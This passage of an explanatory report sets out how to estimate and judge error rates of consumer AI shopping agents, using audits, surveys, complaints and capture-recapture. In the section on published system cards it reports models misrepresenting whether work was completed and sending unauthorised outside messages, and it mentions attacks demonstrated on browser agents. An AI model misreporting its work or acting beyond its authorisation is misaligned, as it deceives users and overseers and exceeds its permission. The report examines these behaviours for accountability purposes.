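Complaint totals have the same weakness as the posts at Meta, and others besides. People complain more after a story has been in the news, so the total can jump even if the agent hasn't changed. Someone who receives the wrong groceries may complain about the shop, and the regulator may then file the case under food retail. Meta's terms hold users responsible for the agent's actions, so some people may think complaining is pointless. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, which gives users there a clearer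 basis for a complaint. A higher complaint rate per user in the UK than in the US would not necessarily mean that Muse makes more mistakes in the UK.

Anyone using complaint data should check each record for whether an agent took the action, which agent it was, and when it acted. If the records don't show whether an agent was involved, a search for words such as "AI" or "assistant" will also return complaints about customer service chatbots.

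### Asking users what happened

A provider can find many errors that users never report by asking users about a random sample of their agents' actions. For purchases, it could ask seven and 30 days later whether the right item arrived at the expected price and, if not, what the user did about it. It should ask about one particular order, since few people could say how often their agent has made a mistake this year.

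Suppose a provider asks users about 1,000 purchases, 800 users answer, and twelve report a consequential error. Of those twelve, seven returned the item, one disputed the payment and four kept what they got. The company that handled the dispute would know of one of the twelve errors, and the shops would have seven returns with no sign that an agent was involved.

Twelve errors among 800 answers is a rate of 15 per 1,000. People with a bad experience may be more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower. If none of the 200 who didn't answer had a problem, the rate would be 12 per 1,000. It could also be higher, because some users won't have noticed an extra fee or a warranty they never asked for. Showing users the final order next to their original request would help them spot such errors, perhaps while they can still get a refund.

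## Combining the records into a rate and judging a published one

Some errors appear only in surveys, and others appear only in traces because users never noticed them. A provider that wants a single error rate has to combine these records, weight each correctly and work out how much the missing ones could change the result. In the invented example below, a provider's agent took 1,000,000 committing actions in one month.

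### From 4,000 audited actions to a monthly rate

Users confirmed 920,000 of the actions, and the agent took the other 80,000 without confirmation. Reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 actions from each group and count the errors that took effect.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing actions | 920,000 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Actions audited | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
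| Errors found | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Error rate in the sample | 0.3% | 1.0% | |
| Actions that each audited one represents | 460 | 40 | |
| **Estimated errors** | **2,760** | **800** | **3,560** |

The estimated rate is 3,560 errors in a million actions, or 0.36%. Without the weighting, 26 errors in 4,000 audited actions would give 0.65%.

For the margin of error, the provider first calculates a standard error for each group:

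number of actions × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of actions audited. This gives about 1,125 for the confirmed actions and 178 for the others. The combined standard error is √(1,125² + 178²), or about 1,139. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2,230, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 1,300 to 5,800 errors.

This method is rough when one group has only six errors. Combining exact intervals for the two groups gives about 1,800 to 6,800. With either method, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the confirmed actions, where one more error in the sample would add 460 to the estimated total. If the reviewers read 8,000 confirmed actions and found the same rate, the approximate interval would narrow to between 2,400 and 4,700.

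Users confirmed 92% of the actions, but that figure is not the agent's confirmation recall, because some of the other 80,000 actions may have needed no confirmation. The estimate also leaves out false reports, which belong on a separate line.

### Bounds for what the audit missed

In the example so far, reviewers could sample from all million actions and recognise every error. Suppose instead that 20,000 actions have no stored trace, 150,000 belong to users who declined to share their data, and 40,000 are bookings for dates that haven't arrived. The reviewers sampled from the rest.

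The provider finds a lower bound for each gap by assuming that the missing actions contain no errors. For the users who declined, that leaves 0.356% of 850,000 actions, or about 3,030 errors. If every missing action were an error, the total would be about 153,000. This is a true upper bound but of little use, so the provider can add a tighter one based on a stated assumption, such as that missing actions are errors three times as often as the others.

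Errors that only the user could recognise need a different calculation, because the reviewers have already marked those actions as correct. Suppose the provider asks users about a random 2,000 actions that look correct in the trace, 1,600 users answer, and two of them describe an error. To calculate the lower bound, assume that the 400 who didn't answer had no errors.

| Gap | Lower bound | Upper bound if the error rate is three times as high | Upper bound if every unknown case is an error |
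|---|---|---|---|
| No stored trace | 3,490 | 3,700 | 23,500 |
| User declined to share data | 3,030 | 4,630 | 153,000 |
| Booking date still to come | 3,420 | 3,840 | 43,400 |
| Only the user could recognise the error | 4,560 | 5,300 | 204,000 |

Each row shows the effect of one gap alone. If all four apply and no action falls into more than one of the first three groups, the total is between about 3,600 and 7,500 under the narrower assumption. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the approximate interval, 1,300 and 5,800, gives a range of roughly 1,800 to 10,700. That puts the rate between about 0.2% and 1.1%, compared with the provider's 0.36%, without accounting for sampling error in a survey that found only two errors.

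The factor of three is a judgement, but the provider can partly check it. It may know how often users who declined to share data ask for refunds or contact support, even though it can't read their sessions. If they do so no more often than other users, a factor of three is probably too pessimistic.

Users can also change their minds about what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people supervising an agent and found that participants' criteria for a correct result often shifted as they worked. One participant noticed an error but considered it acceptable. This is another reason for a survey to show users their original request. Users may also accept some actions that reviewers had marked as errors, and each confirmed error in the sample that is reclassified this way would lower the total by 460.

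### Estimating a total from complaints and surveys

A smaller provider with no reviewers can still make a rough estimate from two separate sources of reports. Suppose complaints reveal 60 errors in a month and follow-up surveys reveal 50, with ten errors in both. A fifth of the errors from the surveys therefore also led to a complaint. If the same is true of all errors, 60 complaints imply 300 errors:

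60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300.

The two sources contain only 100 different errors between them, so about 200 appear in neither.

Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, which reduces the bias in small samples. For the example, it gives

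(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 282,

with a 95% interval of about 150 to 410.

The interval is valid only under four assumptions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out. Both sources must cover the same defined population, it must be possible to match cases reliably, neither source may depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source.

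Complaints and surveys probably violate the last two. A user who loses $500 is likely both to complain and to answer a survey, while a user who receives the wrong yoghurt may do neither. In the next table, complaints and surveys are independent within each kind of error, but users report some kinds more often than others.

| | Expensive errors | Cheap errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 600 | 650 |
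| Found through complaints | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found through surveys | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Found through both | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 50 | 600 | 300 |

The combined estimate is less than half the true total. When errors in one source are more likely than other errors to appear in the second, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Estimating each kind of error separately fixes this here, but an overlap of two errors is far too small to rely on in practice.

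The estimate is too high when an error in one source is less likely to appear in the other. Users who have complained and received a refund may consider the matter closed and ignore the survey. If five of the ten users in both sources ignored it, the surveys would reveal 45 errors with an overlap of five, and the estimate would rise from 300 to 540.

Failed matches have the same effect. If the provider recognises only seven of the ten errors as the same in both sources, it will estimate about 430 errors. Such failures are likely when someone other than the user complains. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that a person harmed by an agent usually can't tell which session or which operator was responsible. The recipient of a misdirected payslip, for example, may know only whose email account it came from.

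A provider can't settle the question of independence with only two sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, cites earlier work for the claim that nobody can directly test the assumptions of independence and equal chance. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether some sources depend on each other requires another one. An audit of traces would be a good third source because it can find errors that the user never noticed, such as an extra fee, which won't appear in complaints or surveys however many the provider collects.

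### Questions for a published rate

Most readers of a published rate won't have the provider's records, but they can ask what the figure includes. The table applies seven questions to two invented claims.

| Question | "99% of purchases were approved" | "0.1% of orders were disputed" |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as an error? | Nothing, since approval doesn't mean the purchase was right | An objection to a charge, which may be about regret or a late delivery |
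| Per what? | Purchases made, or requests shown to users? | Orders placed by agents, or all orders? |
| In which product and period? | Did users have the default settings? | How long after the order did counting stop? |
| Who judged? | The user, perhaps in one second | The card issuer, usually without the user's instruction |
| How many cases? | 99 out of 100, or 990,000 out of a million? | One out of 1,000, or 1,000 out of a million? |
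| How did the company handle missing records? | Did it include purchases with no request, and requests that expired? | Did it include orders that the shop refunded before any dispute? |
| Do approved errors count? | Yes, but as successes | Only if the customer disputes them |

The approval claim has two possible meanings. If it refers to purchases made, 1% went through without approval, or 10,000 in every million. If it refers to approval requests shown, users refused 1% of them, and as the two-world example showed, that refusal rate can occur with very different error rates.

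The dispute claim leads to an error rate only with two more figures:

error rate = dispute rate × share of disputes caused by agent errors ÷ share of errors that users dispute.

A dispute rate of 0.1% can imply different error rates. If half the disputes concern agent errors and users dispute one error in 20, the error rate is 0.1% × 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 1%. If a fifth of the disputes concern agent errors and users dispute half of those errors, the error rate is 0.04%. The dispute rate is itself uncertain when there are few cases, since one dispute in 1,000 orders is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.6%.

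The provider in the first example could answer most of the questions in one sentence: "In March, an estimated 3.6 of every 1,000 committing actions by our shopping agent were consequential errors, including errors that users approved (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8; our staff audited 4,000 actions and could not examine 21% of the month's total)."

### What providers have published and legislators have proposed

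No provider appears to have published a rate like that by late 2026. The forecasts in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card come closest in method. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used an automated system to label the results. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

The card answers several of the seven questions. It gives the denominator and names the model. It states that OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI also ran the simulation on the previous model and compared the forecasts with that model's behaviour in real use. For misaligned behaviour, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

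One of the forecasts covers a behavior close to a consequential error, misrepresenting whether work was completed. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do this about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. However, the forecast covers chat, and OpenAI left out conversations with images or other media. Applying the same rule to a computer-use agent would exclude nearly every session, because the agent works from screenshots.

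OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also reports unauthorised messages or other outside communication in 1.4% of cases in its adversarial work tasks, with the confirmation policy on, which is the default for users. The card defines the product and the setting well enough, but its results table doesn't include the number of cases. The card also reports about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work at OpenAI. That percentage would be the same whether the flags fell from 100 to 47 per million tasks or from 10,000 to 4,700.

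Incident catalogues, like the posts about Muse, have no denominator. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, 17 of which involved browser agents. Of the 199, 72 caused harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, so the mix of incidents depends partly on what researchers choose to test. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a campaign with many victims can count as one record.

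US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill proposes a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. It would also generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, according to *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026). These records would supply the count of committing actions needed to calculate any error rate, but neither article mentions a duty to publish one.

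The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for auditable records. NIST's draft paper of February 2026 proposes starting with agents that work inside organisations and leaving consumer agents that work across companies for later.

### What an outside researcher could check

A researcher who receives only aggregate counts can redo the arithmetic. From the first table of the invented case, they can recalculate the 3,560 errors and their interval, or notice if a provider has published the unweighted 0.65%. With counts of missing traces and unanswered surveys, they could also work out the bounds. They could also compare the estimate with other totals. If the provider had paid 9,000 refunds that month for mistakes it attributed to its agent, an estimate of 3,560 errors would need an explanation.

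Privacy rules can remove the rarest cases from such counts. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic excluded groups of similar actions that involved too few calls or customers. A provider that applied the same rule to errors might drop a single $40,000 payment to the wrong person. Merging small categories into larger ones would protect users' privacy and keep these errors in the total.

Aggregate counts don't show whether the reviewers judged correctly. To check that, the researcher needs a sample of traces with personal details removed, and should draw it at random from a complete list of committing actions instead of letting the provider choose. When removing names, the provider should give each person a consistent alias, such as "Contact A" or "Contact B". If it replaces every name with "[name]", a payslip sent to the wrong Maria looks the same as one sent to the right Maria.

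A small sample is more useful for testing the reviewers than the rate. If the researcher rereads 500 actions that the reviewers passed and finds no errors, the reviewers could still have missed errors in up to 0.6% of such actions, which is more than the published 0.36%. Rereading all 26 reported errors takes little time and would show whether the provider applied its own definition.

With the user's consent, the researcher can also ask the merchant what it sold, delivered and refunded. The merchant's records can reveal a second charge made after the last screenshot, or show that a refund the agent reported never happened. As with surveys, the researcher should ask a random selection of users for consent. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users agree, and the merchants' records reveal three errors missing from the provider's count. That is 1% of those who agreed, but it could be as little as 0.3% of everyone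 asked if the other 700 had no such errors.

Finding the order that matches a trace may be the hardest part, since the merchant and the provider may use different identifiers for the same purchase. Luitel proposes a random task reference that travels with each request and appears in every company's records. The reference would contain no names or account numbers, and would be short-lived because even a random code can link someone's activity across services. If the companies kept it with their records, a researcher could match orders to traces without knowing who the customer was.
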